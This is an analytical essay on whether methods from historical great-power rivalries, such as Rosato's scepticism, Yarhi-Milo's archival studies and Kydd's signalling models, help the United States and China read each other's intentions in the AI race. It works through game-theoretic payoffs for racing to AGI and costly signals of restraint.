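# Where lessons from territorial rivalries fail for reading intentions in AI competition

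## What it means to read a rival's intentions, and why AI is a hard case

Governments have to act on guesses about what other governments plan to do. Historians and political scientists have studied how good those guesses are, mostly through great-power rivalries between about 1870 and 1990, in which the rivals' aims concerned land, alliances or armaments. Scholars still disagree about whether great powers can know each other's intentions at all. Rosato (2014) doubts that they can in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, and Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) reply to him in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?*

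The United States and China now have to read each other's intentions in artificial intelligence (AI). Writers often compare this to older rivalries, using terms such as "arms race" and "deterrence", but the comparison may not fit. A battleship belongs to a government and has one main use, whereas an AI model usually belongs to a company, which may sell it to banks, schools and armies.

### Intention, capability and interest

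An intention is what an actor plans to do, a capability is what it is able to do, and an interest is what it would gain by doing it. Germany's naval building before the First World War illustrates the difference. Foreign observers could count the battleships, which were a capability. Germany's interest was also fairly plain, because its colonies and overseas trade lay within reach of the British navy and it stood to gain from a fleet that would make Britain hesitate. Observers had more difficulty establishing what Germany meant to do with the ships.

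Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, judged the German fleet by what it could do. He told King Edward VII that if the fleet became superior, the German army could conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Jervis (1978) agreed that the German navy was an instrument against Britain. But he argued that the British often overlooked what the Germans knew well, that Britain's own navy threatened German trade whether or not Britain wanted it to.

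### The security dilemma

Jervis calls this predicament the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Bars on the windows protect a house without threatening the neighbors, but a navy built to keep shipping lanes open can also raid other states' coasts.

The security dilemma makes it hard to tell a security seeker, which wants to be safe, from a dominance seeker, which wants control over others. Both may build the same ships. If one security seeker mistakes another for a dominance seeker, it will arm against it, and the other may misread that in turn. Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) credits Jervis with explaining how states whose goals are fundamentally compatible can still end up in competition and at war.

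A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis reprints, shows the misreading applied to a technology with both civilian and military uses. It compared the possible outcomes of building railways toward Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. According to the memorandum, a British line would bring a "defensive advantage", a Russian line would bring an "offensive advantage", and if both countries built, the two would cancel out at considerable expense. The memorandum left out the possibility that neither would build.

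Wrongly trusting a rival is more dangerous for some states than for others. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait until an adversary had made its intentions clear, because it was an island. Austria had strong powers all around it and would already be in grave danger by then. Americans debating the hydrogen bomb disagreed about how dangerous it would be to fall behind. Opponents of a crash program thought the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while advocates held that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Many people hold the advocates' view about AI, and someone who holds it will not wait for good evidence of a rival's intentions.

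### The technology and the people who build it

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires a system at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires this only on most tasks, and notes that a few people believe AGI has already arrived. A government that announces it wants AGI may therefore mean a system that is still far off or one already on sale.

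Superintelligence is AI far beyond human ability. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short if AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement.

In Washington, "superintelligence" has recently acquired another meaning. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", though the order left the existing legal definitions alone for the time being (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). More than two months later, usage was still unsettled, according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). Days before the order, the United States and China had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz reported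 in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen in November, they discussed superintelligence without going into a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). An observer cannot tell from the word alone whether such talks concern machines beyond human ability or AI software of every kind.

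Building a leading model takes a great deal of compute, the processing power of specialised chips in data centers. AI is also dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications, and often the same model serves both. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, cites reports that American planners used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a 20-month-old commercial model, to prepare recent operations in Iran.

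The actors are the two governments and a fairly small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in the United States and Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. Graylin, who has spent 35 years in the technology business, says the Chinese companies are fierce competitors that fight one another far more than they coordinate, but that the state can still direct them when it believes critical interests are at stake. He also says neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before the company became famous in January 2025. If he is right, an American analyst studying Beijing's plans would have learned little about what one of China's leading laboratories was about to do, because Beijing did not know either.

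### Five aims that go by one name

"China's AI intentions" or "America's AI intentions" can refer to at least five different things.

- Building AGI first. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for this purpose, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recount.
- Spreading AI through the economy. Graylin sees this as the main Chinese effort, and points to cheap, "good enough" products such as ByteDance's Doubao chatbot, with more than 100 million daily users.
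- Military use. This need not involve the newest models. By Graylin's account an army needs systems that it has tested, certified and fitted into its operations, and American certification for national security work can take more than a year.
- Denying AI to others, chiefly through controls on the export of advanced chips.
- Accepting limits. Before the Shenzhen meeting the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the new dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. The same report, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), recalls that Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails, because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

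A single policy can serve several aims at once. A January 2025 executive order (reproduced by CustomsMobile) commits the United States to "global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. A Chinese reader could take that as a plan to reach AGI first, to sell the most software, or to build up the US military.

Fast progress is easy to confuse with racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count a country as racing to AGI only if the goal of reaching it first is the main driver of its actions on advanced AI. By that definition, a country whose companies improve their models to win customers is not racing, however fast they improve them. An outsider can at least try to measure speed, but must also know the motive to call it a race.

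### Why a wrong reading could start a race

The argument for racing depends on a belief about the rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, reconstruct the argument from four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever alone controls it gains a decisive strategic advantage (enough to dominate everyone else), that a country's security and prosperity depend on who holds that advantage, and that some other actor is already racing or probably will. They point out that if the last assumption is false, there is no urgent need to race.

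They express the argument as a table of payoffs, warning that only the order of the numbers matters. They then lower the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1, because haste raises the risk of catastrophes such as preventive war or loss of control over the AI. They also lower the payoff to a lone racer from 4 to 3, because a narrow lead may not bring domination and a rival can steal a model or sabotage a data center. The table shows both versions beside a Stag Hunt, a game Jervis takes from Rousseau, in which hunters do best if they trap a stag together but any of them may leave to chase a rabbit.

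| Outcome, and its value to one side | Argument for racing | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this side races | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both sides race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the first set of numbers, a government does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a government that plays it once has no use for information about the rival's plans. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy with the revised numbers. This is correct in the strict sense, because a government that races alone now does no better than it would under mutual restraint. But it does no worse either, so a government with even slight doubt that its rival will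 hold back would still race.

In the Stag Hunt, a government's best choice depends on whether it expects its rival to race. Racing alone leaves it worse off than mutual restraint would, perhaps because it may lose control of its own system. Let p be the probability that the rival races. Compared with restraint, racing gains 1 with probability p and loses 1 with probability 1 − p, so it is the better choice only if p is above one half. If coming second is worth −3 instead of the table's 0, the threshold falls to one fifth. The numbers are only illustrative, but the result restates Jervis's point about Britain and Austria that the more a government fears exploitation, the less evidence it needs before it acts on suspicion.

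Which game applies may depend on the aim. Graylin thinks the commercial side of the competition resembles a repeated Stag Hunt and the national security side resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's better argument is that p, which has been treated as fixed so far, depends partly on what the other country does. A country that races changes the incentives its rival perceives, and may persuade the rival that mutual restraint is hopeless. Suppose the rival always races against a country that races, and races with probability q against one that holds back. On the revised numbers, racing yields 1 and restraint yields 3 × (1 − q), so restraint is better whenever q is below two thirds. Even on the original argument's numbers, restraint is better when q is below one third.

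A government therefore needs to know whether its rival would race even if the government did not. The rival may not yet have a plan for that case. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race regardless, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet, but they warn that it may feel compelled to start if the American belief in a race takes hold.

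### Opaque, fluid, inferable

Aims about AGI may differ from the war aims of the older rivalries in three ways. They may be more opaque (harder to observe), more fluid (quicker to change), and more inferable (easier to work out from indirect evidence). Governments in the older rivalries also hid their war plans, so the standard of openness for comparison is not very high.

One argument that AI makes a rival's intentions hard to read is that the technology itself is hard to observe. AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", as Rendall and colleagues put it, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) adds that work on AGI goes on inside commercial clouds, where outsiders can hardly monitor it. Both remarks concern what a rival has or is doing rather than what it intends, but they still bear on intentions. Grey inferred the plan from the ships, and an observer who cannot count a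 rival's AI systems cannot reason the same way. On the other side, Chinese laboratories disclose more about their designs than navies did. Graylin notes that they usually publish detailed technical papers with each major model, and that anyone can download most of the models.

Rivals' intentions could always change, so this makes AI a harder case only if they now change faster. Jervis gave as a general reason for mistrust that "minds can be changed, new leaders can come to power", and that a state content today may become dissatisfied later. American chip policy offers some evidence of faster change, though it is weak. The US government loosened its controls to let Nvidia's H200 chips go to China under certain conditions, then tightened its restrictions on advanced chips just before the Shenzhen summit, as BigGo Finance reported. But a government may loosen and tighten controls to gain leverage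 in trade talks without changing its underlying aim.

Observers infer a rival's aim from the evidence it leaves. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no race to AGI was under way because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many companies gave their models away. They reasoned that all of this would be unlikely in a real race. The strength of such an argument depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one aim than under the other. An observation with a ratio of 1 is not evidence for either aim. The ratio for the free release of models may be closer to 1 than it first appears. Graylin attributes these releases to commercial motives, saying that Alibaba wanted customers for its cloud services and DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers.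 A company could have those motives whether or not its government was racing.

The three properties can vary separately. Germany's battleships were easy to see and slow to build, yet their purpose remained in dispute. In AI, a rival's aim could be easy to infer but quick to change. Suppose that company accounts and construction sites showed beyond reasonable doubt that a government was putting its money into factory robots and chatbots, with no serious effort toward AGI. The next year, a new leader or a laboratory result that made AGI look close might change that aim, and many of the same chips and data centers would serve the new one.

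## What diplomatic history teaches, and the conditions behind each lesson

### Rosato's case against trust

The political scientist Sebastian Rosato argues that great powers can almost never be confident that a rival means them no harm. He made the argument briefly in 2015, in the Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, and at length in his book *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021). He defines intentions as a state's plans to threaten or use force over the medium to long term.

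A government cannot see such plans. Even in a democracy, only a handful of people know them, and they want to keep them secret and can lie if pressed. Outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence. Rosato thinks this evidence is usually compatible with both peaceful and aggressive plans, so that its likelihood ratio is close to 1. An aggressor may also act peaceful to lull its victims, and a peaceful state may act tough to deter attack.

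The Belfer Center brief considers several kinds of indirect evidence and rejects each of them:

- Goals. Historians with archives and hindsight still disagree about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or hegemony. Even a known security seeker may plan to make itself safe by eliminating its rivals.
- Form of government. Democratic leaders can use their authority and their privileged access to information to get the policies they want, including war.
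- Armaments. States seldom disarm much, because doing so leaves them vulnerable and suggests weak resolve. Nor can they agree on which weapons are defensive, as the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 showed.
- Institutions. Rosato says that bodies such as the League of Nations and the United Nations did not make members explicitly renounce force and did not allow penalties for breaking the rules.
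- Past behavior. This is a guide only if the same leader has the same goals in the same domestic and international circumstances.

The point about institutions is overstated. The UN Charter does oblige members to refrain from force, and it lets the Security Council impose sanctions, although the five permanent members can veto any measure against themselves. The point about past behavior is stronger, especially for AGI. Observers in 1938 could look at how Germany had used an army before, but by most definitions no government has yet had AGI, so there is no record of how one would use it.

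Rosato considers all these difficulties minor compared with the problem of future intentions. A government that learned its rival's present plans would still not know the rival's later plans, since, as Jervis also warned, leaders change and so do their minds. Rosato lists technological innovation among the events that lead great powers to revise their plans. AGI would be a very large innovation, and a government may not decide what to do with it until it is close, in which case there would be no plan for even perfect espionage to discover before then.

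But this argument applies to every state at all times, including close allies, so it does not by itself distinguish AI rivals from earlier rivals.

Rosato tested his theory on five pairs of great powers that other scholars believe trusted each other: Germany and Russia under Bismarck (1871–90), Britain and the United States (1895–1906), France and Germany (1919–30), Japan and the United States (1919–30), and the two superpowers at the end of the Cold War (1985–90). He found that in all five the governments remained acutely uncertain about each other's intentions. Irfan explains how this fits with the absence of war in a review of Rosato's book, *Sebastian Rosato, Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2023). On Rosato's account, Britain stopped competing with the United States because it was short of resources and had enemies closer to home, so its restraint is poor evidence that it trusted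 the Americans.

### The replies and Rosato's answer

Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen responded to Rosato in the journal *International Security*. Each had defended a different kind of evidence in earlier work.

In a passage that Yarhi-Milo quotes in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), Glaser writes that a military buildup can convince an adversary that a state wants to expand for reasons other than security. Verified limits on offensive weapons can have the opposite effect, provided observers can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Kydd's formal models of reassurance concern gestures that would require too great a sacrifice from an aggressor. Haas, who studied domestic institutions, found that most American leaders did not believe in Mikhail Gorbachev's commitment to liberalism until he proposed major democratic reforms. Greater tolerance and respect for human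 rights had not been enough. Owen is known for work on the democratic peace, in which liberal states trust states they regard as liberal.

Rosato's *Against Optimism* sorts the opposing views into six arguments and rejects them all as logically and empirically flawed. The first is that states sometimes get firsthand information about intentions. The next three are that declarations, interests and actions can each be reliable guides. The last two are that many weak clues add up to a strong one, and that present intentions help to predict future ones.

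The argument about weak clues deserves more credit, because weak clues can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a rival is a security seeker, then sees five independent signs that are each twice as probable from a security seeker as from a dominance seeker. The odds become 32 to 1, a probability of about 97 percent. But if all five signs have a common cause unrelated to the rival's aims, the observer has learned little. American intelligence agencies attributed Gorbachev's conciliatory moves to Soviet economic weakness, so they took each new concession as further evidence of weakness and not as evidence of a change in aims. Commercial motives might similarly explain an AI company's free models, cheap products and published research all at once, leaving a foreign analyst with one clue instead of three.

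Whether estimates of a rival's intentions are useful also depends on how confident a government needs to be. In the Stag Hunt described earlier, racing was the better choice only if the rival was more likely than not to race. A government that puts the probability at 10 percent does not trust its rival in Rosato's sense, but not racing is still its better choice. So estimates of intentions could be useful even if Rosato is right that trust is rare. His pessimism becomes decisive when the stakes are extreme. If coming second is worth −98 instead of 0, the threshold falls to 1 percent, and hardly any evidence about a rival could bring a government's estimate below that. People who think that a rival with AGI would dominate everyone else see the stakes as nearly this extreme.

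It is also easier to discover that a rival is about to attack than to confirm that it is peaceful. In February 2022 President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade Ukraine, and he was right. According to War on the Rocks' *Can Intelligence Tell How Far Putin Will Go?* (2022), American and British intelligence had apparently learned the intentions of an isolated autocrat who relied on a few advisers, though the public may not find out how for decades. This counts against the claim that firsthand knowledge is out of reach. But the plan was hostile and only days from execution. It would be much harder to establish that a government has no plan to attack and will not form one in the next ten years. Whether China would race to AGI if the United States did not is a question of this harder kind.

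### What leaders and intelligence services looked at

Rosato and his critics disagree about what a careful observer could know. Yarhi-Milo studied what observers in government paid attention to. Her article and the book that followed, *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), cover three cases: British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and the Carter and second Reagan administrations' views of the Soviet Union. She used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, as well as interviews with former officials.

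She divided perceived intentions into three types. An expansionist state is determined to extend its power, an opportunistic one would like to but will not sacrifice much to do it, and a status quo state wants to keep what it has. For each case she asked whether assessments changed with a given indicator, and whether officials cited that indicator as their reason. This let her compare three explanations of how observers judge intentions. They might judge by the adversary's armaments, or by actions that demand some sacrifice, such as invasions, withdrawals and treaties. Her own explanation is that they attend selectively. Leaders notice what fits their expectations and what is vivid to them, while intelligence services rely on what they are best at measuring.

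In the Carter case, three people drew different conclusions from the same events. When Soviet and Cuban forces helped Ethiopia in 1978, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, thought Moscow had "a larger design in mind". The secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, saw only attempts to exploit "targets of opportunity", and Carter agreed with him. The invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 changed Carter's mind but not Vance's. Yarhi-Milo attributes Carter's change partly to a sense of personal betrayal, because he believed he had reached an understanding with Leonid Brezhnev in Vienna six months before. None of the three cited the Soviet military buildup as a reason for his view, and Brzezinski hardly mentioned it, although it would have helped his argument.

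The intelligence agencies did the reverse, and all argued from Soviet military strength. They still disagreed about Soviet intentions, with the CIA seeing opportunism and the Defense Intelligence Agency seeing expansionism. George Tenet, who later headed the CIA, admitted that intelligence is better at "counting heads than divining what is going on inside them".

Ronald Reagan met Gorbachev at four summits and came to call him a friend. By the middle of 1988, Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, believed that Soviet aims had changed. The withdrawal from Afghanistan and Gorbachev's plans for competitive elections helped persuade them, but so did their liking for the Soviet leaders they dealt with. Caspar Weinberger, who as secretary of defense had much less contact with those leaders, never changed his mind. The intelligence community took about a year longer than Reagan to change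 its view. Five days after the Berlin Wall fell, it published an estimate that still treated the Warsaw Pact's intentions as hostile.

Neville Chamberlain also trusted his impressions. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, he wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". The British Chiefs of Staff were measuring German rearmament, and in April 1938 they calculated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942.

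Yarhi-Milo does not try to establish which observers were right, so her study gives no reason to prefer leaders to analysts or analysts to leaders. Personal impressions served Reagan fairly well but misled Chamberlain disastrously, and the Chiefs of Staff were wrong by more than two years. The evidence on the British services is thinner than on the American ones, because the Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence and the Chiefs of Staff rarely discussed intentions. In all three cases a democracy was observing a dictatorship, because the archives of dictatorships are too poor for this kind of work, so the study cannot show how Beijing judges Washington's intentions.

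Two of her findings should worry anyone who assesses AI programs. First, prior beliefs influenced officials' judgments. Brzezinski and Weinberger started out more suspicious of Moscow than their colleagues and read events accordingly. Jervis noticed something similar among Cold War theorists. Those who recommended deterrence and those who worried about a spiral of mutual fear differed mainly in how they perceived Soviet intentions, and the spiral theorists offered little or no evidence for their perception. Second, American analysts reasoned in a circle. They used assumptions about Soviet intentions to project future Soviet forces, then inferred those intentions from the projections. An analyst who assumes that China is racing to AGI could likewise estimate that it has a large hidden stock of chips, then cite that estimate as evidence of the race.

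### Conditions behind the lessons

The rivalries in these studies shared features that AI competition may lack. One is that a state's aims had boundaries, and others could see when it crossed them. In March 1938 Chamberlain reasoned that Hitler wanted to unite Germans and so would not seize the whole of Czechoslovakia. A year later German troops occupied Prague, which proved him wrong. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, remarked that Germany had for the first time used its shock tactics to dominate non-Germans. AI competition has few such boundaries. For example, a government that says it wants AI for economic growth does not visibly cross one when it pays for a larger model.

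Even a clear test of a rival's intentions may be the wrong test. Nevile Henderson, the British ambassador in Berlin, wrote in 1937 that he would doubt that Germany had aggressive intentions toward Britain until it went back on the Anglo-German Naval Agreement. Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939, six weeks after taking Prague. A government that decides in advance which action would prove that China or the United States is racing to AGI could make the same mistake.

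The means of competing also belonged to states and were made for war. Soviet missiles could serve attack or deterrence, but they were clearly not commercial products. This condition did not always hold, since some earlier weapons programs were hidden in civilian industry. Irfan notes that intentions exist in the minds of individuals, and that it is unclear how the intentions of several leaders add up to the intention of a state. This problem is harder when some of the people whose intentions matter work for companies.

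Finally, military preparation was slow and hard to conceal. Large forces sit in known garrisons and have to hold exercises, as the intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal points out in a passage Yarhi-Milo cites. Britain watched German rearmament for about five years before the war.

| Lesson from the older rivalries | Condition it rests on | Does AI meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| A single act can refute a theory about a rival's aims, as the occupation of Prague did | The aim has a boundary, such as a border or a treaty limit | Rarely. No agreed line separates AGI from better software |
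| Outsiders cannot see the plan, because a few officials hold it | The state makes the plan and owns the means | Partly. Governments decide on export controls and military use, while companies direct much of the research |
| Changes in armaments give clues to aims (Glaser's view, which Rosato disputes) | The tools are made for war | Mostly not. The same chips and models serve civilian customers |
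| Intelligence services can follow preparations for years | Preparation is slow and visible | Partly. Data centers take time to build, but their owners can quickly change what they run |
| Leaders judge a rival by meeting its leader, sometimes wrongly | That leader controls the policy | Partly. A president can speak for the government but may not know what a laboratory is about to do |
| Historians can later check who read the rival correctly | The archives open | Not yet, and company records may never open |

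AI competition only partly meets the condition in the second row. Rosato's argument about secrecy concerns war plans, which officials have strong reasons to hide. A company has to tell investors, customers and recruits something about what it is building, so some aims may be easier to learn than war plans were. But a government's plans for using the finished system are still as secret as any war plan, if it has made any.

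### Germany's war aims as a test of the baseline

The table could make intentions in the older rivalries look easier to read than they were. Germany's aims in the First World War are a good way to check this, because historians have had the government's papers for decades.

According to 1914-1918-online's *War Aims and War Aims Discussions (Germany)* (2017), the German leadership had no coherent war aims when the fighting began. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg drew up a set on September 9, 1914, more than a month into the war, when France seemed close to collapse. In this September Programme, he called for German hegemony on the continent, with France economically dependent and Belgium reduced to something like a vassal state. Other neighbors would join a customs association whose members would be equal only in appearance. He also called for an empire in Central Africa, without giving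 details, and was vague about Russia.

Germany's aims then changed with events. As the war went badly, Bethmann-Hollweg privately retreated from the Programme, but he kept promising annexations in public because he feared that the population would not accept a peace without reward. In July 1917 the German parliament passed a resolution for a peace without forcible territorial gains. That autumn the civilian leaders were willing to consider a return to prewar borders in the west, offset by gains at Russia's expense. After Russia's defeat in 1918, German strategists imagined a sphere of rule from the Bay of Biscay to the Urals. A foreign government relying on a perfect copy of the Programme from 1914 would have been badly informed about German aims in 1916 and again in 1918.

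According to 1914-1918-online, none of the responsible leaders ever gave up the demand for control of Belgium, though some were ready to restore the country in late 1917. These statements seem to conflict, but they may mean that the leaders would have traded Belgium away while still wanting it. An outside observer would struggle to tell that willingness to trade from a loss of interest in Belgium.

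Historians have argued for more than sixty years about what the Programme proves. Myton recounts that Fritz Fischer gained access in the 1950s to archives at Potsdam in East Germany, where he found files on the government's war aims. Fischer (1961), in *Germany's Aims in the First World War*, linked those aims to a prewar conviction that Germany's frontiers had become too narrow and that the surrounding powers would never let it expand. He revised his theses during the debate. *Die Fischer-Kontroverse* (2011) reports that by 1965 he was arguing that German leaders had done more in July 1914 than accept the risk of a great war. Jarausch (2012), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, notes that Egmont Zechlin led the West German scholars who opposed Fischer. Zechlin regarded Germany's aims as defensive. More recent research often treats the Programme as a loose collection of demands from different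 groups.

The Programme is good evidence of what the chancellor was prepared to put on paper in September, but much weaker evidence of why Germany went to war in July. If Germany had planned to conquer its neighbors, we would expect such a document once victory seemed near, but we would expect a similar one if it had entered the war without a plan and suddenly thought it was winning. The vagueness about Russia and Africa fits improvisation a little better. Fischer therefore needed evidence from before the war, and a widespread conviction that frontiers were too narrow does not show that the government had a plan to expand them.

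It is also unclear whether the Programme was an intention in the strict sense. *Understanding the Challenge of China's Rise*, a review of writing on intentions in English and Chinese, argues that intentions need to be defined separately from aspirations, motives and goals. Bethmann-Hollweg's list could have been a plan, a wish or a way of satisfying his domestic critics, and the fact that it was an internal document does not settle which. O'Mahoney (2015), in *Why Did They Do That?*, disputes the common advice to trust private papers over public statements, arguing that people do not systematically reveal their true reasons in private. He also thinks blanket skepticism goes too far, because evidence for any claim is imperfect. Scholars can still compare explanations by how well each accounts for different kinds of evidence.

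### Which contrasts with AI survive

Germany's enemies could not have learned its full war aims in August 1914, because its own leaders had not settled them, and scholars with access to the files still disagree about them. Hidden or undecided aims therefore do not distinguish AI competition from territorial rivalry. A stronger argument for a difference is that AI removes evidence observers used to have, which is partly true. In 1914 an army had to move toward the places it meant to take, and other governments could see it gathering. A company or government can switch a data center from chatbots to AGI research without moving anything.

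The claim that AI aims are unusually fluid is harder to defend. German aims expanded and contracted within four years, mostly in response to what seemed possible. The same question has come up in the current dispute over China. David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan see continuity in Chinese statements of what the country wants. Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026), in *Correspondence*, reply that Beijing has become more willing to take risks as its capabilities have grown, even if its goals are the same. If AI capabilities grow faster than armies did, ambitions could grow faster too, but the link between power and ambition would not be new.

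Private interests also influenced national aims in past territorial rivalries. The industrialist August Thyssen sent the German government demands for annexation. Heavy industry paid for propaganda in favor of a victorious peace, and in June 1915 leading trade associations backed an annexationist petition with 1,347 signatures. A British analyst who read only official papers would have missed much of the pressure on Bethmann-Hollweg. But Thyssen could not conquer an ore field himself, so he had to persuade the government to do it. A leading AI company, by contrast, might build AGI before its government had decided that it wanted AGI, and the government would then have to form its intentions after AGI already existed.

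## What signalling theory predicts when the arms are also products

Rosato and his critics disagree about whether a rival's actions can be a reliable guide to its intentions. In signalling theory, an act reveals an actor's aim only if an actor with a different aim would have lost too much by doing it. A promise of peace usually fails this test, because a dominance seeker can make one as easily as a security seeker can. An act that passes the test is called a costly signal.

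In international relations, theorists developed signalling theory mainly for troops, fortifications and arms treaties, which cost governments money and earn them none. AI models and data centers earn revenue, so a country has a reason to build them whatever its aims toward its rivals, and it gives up revenue if it holds them back.

### How a costly gesture can build trust

Andrew Kydd, one of the scholars who replied to Rosato, built the standard model of how rivals come to trust each other. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), he concluded that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. He used the model to discuss Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out a later version, from Kydd's 2005 book, with payoffs simple enough to work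 through by hand.

Two states meet twice. Each time, they simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect, and after the first meeting each sees what the other did. Neither knows whether the other seeks security or dominance.

| Outcome | Value to a security seeker | Value to a dominance seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| Only this side defects | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
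| Only the rival defects | −1 | −1 |

Both types lose the same amount if the rival betrays them. But only a dominance seeker gives up a gain when it cooperates with a cooperative rival, because it gets 1 when it could have had 2. A security seeker is therefore always somewhat more willing to risk cooperating, and Kydd's result depends on that difference.

If the states met only once, a security seeker would cooperate only if it thought its rival was at least 50 percent likely to be a security seeker too. If each puts that probability at 20 percent, both defect, even if both want only security.

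Now suppose the stakes at the first meeting are half those at the second, which halves all the first payoffs. Suppose also that a security seeker cooperates at the second meeting only with a rival that cooperated at the first.

- A security seeker that cooperates at first has a 20 percent chance of gaining 1 now and 2 later, and an 80 percent chance of losing 0.5. On average it gains 0.2. By defecting it would gain only 0.1.
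- A dominance seeker that cooperates at first has a 20 percent chance of gaining 0.5 now and, by betraying its partner, 2 later. It also has an 80 percent chance of losing 0.5. On average it gains 0.1. By defecting at once it would gain 0.2.

The security seeker cooperates and the dominance seeker does not, so after the first meeting each state knows which type the other is. Two security seekers can then cooperate on the more important matter.

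The stakes of the first meeting must be neither too low nor too high. If it is only a tenth as important as the second, a dominance seeker does better to cooperate and betray later. If it is twice as important, a security seeker will not risk cooperating. With trust at 20 percent, the first meeting has to be between 0.4 and about 0.67 times as important as the second. With trust at 10 percent, the range is 0.2 to 0.25. The range never disappears, which is why Kydd could write that security seekers can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". But it becomes very narrow, and diplomats cannot set the stakes of a negotiation that precisely. When Yoder and Haynes tested the model in a laboratory, low initial trust did more damage than Kydd's argument implies.

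The model gives grounds for hope about AI if both governments are in fact security seekers. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) takes roughly that view of the race to superintelligence, calling it a trust dilemma, which has the same logic as the Stag Hunt. Washington and Beijing have agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious AI incidents, but by Kydd's logic this does little to show that either is a security seeker. A dominance seeker would agree to the channel too, because it would give up very little by doing so.

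### Four ways to make a signal costly

Theorists long recognised two kinds of costly signal, sunk costs and tied hands. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2021) added installment costs and reducible costs. The four differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether its later conduct changes the amount. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, gives AI examples of each.

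| Form | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Large investments in facilities for testing AI |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes. The sender pays only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Installment costs | Later, often year after year | No | Sustained verification of AI systems, and accounting for the use of chips in data centers |
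| Reducible costs | At once | Yes. The sender can earn some of the cost back | Investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can follow |

A sunk cost is informative only if one type of state is more willing to pay it than the other. This may not be true of test facilities, because a dominance seeker also wants weapons that work and needs somewhere to test them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) make a similar point about research on getting AI models to follow instructions. Developers and governments would want to fund this research anyway, so funding it is weak evidence of restraint.

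An honest government loses nothing by tying its hands, because it is penalised only if it breaks its word. But it is hard to find someone to impose the penalty. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country appeared to gain by it. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, thinks promises of restraint generally have this weakness. Publics are more likely to punish leaders for concessions than for toughness, so a leader can stake a reputation on a threat more easily than on a promise to hold back.

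Patell and Guest suggest one form of tied hands that depends on AI being a product. Developers publish specifications for how their models should behave. The United States could have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into these specifications, and could require a public process for changing them. A government could still get around the text, but only by changing or evading a document that its rivals could read.

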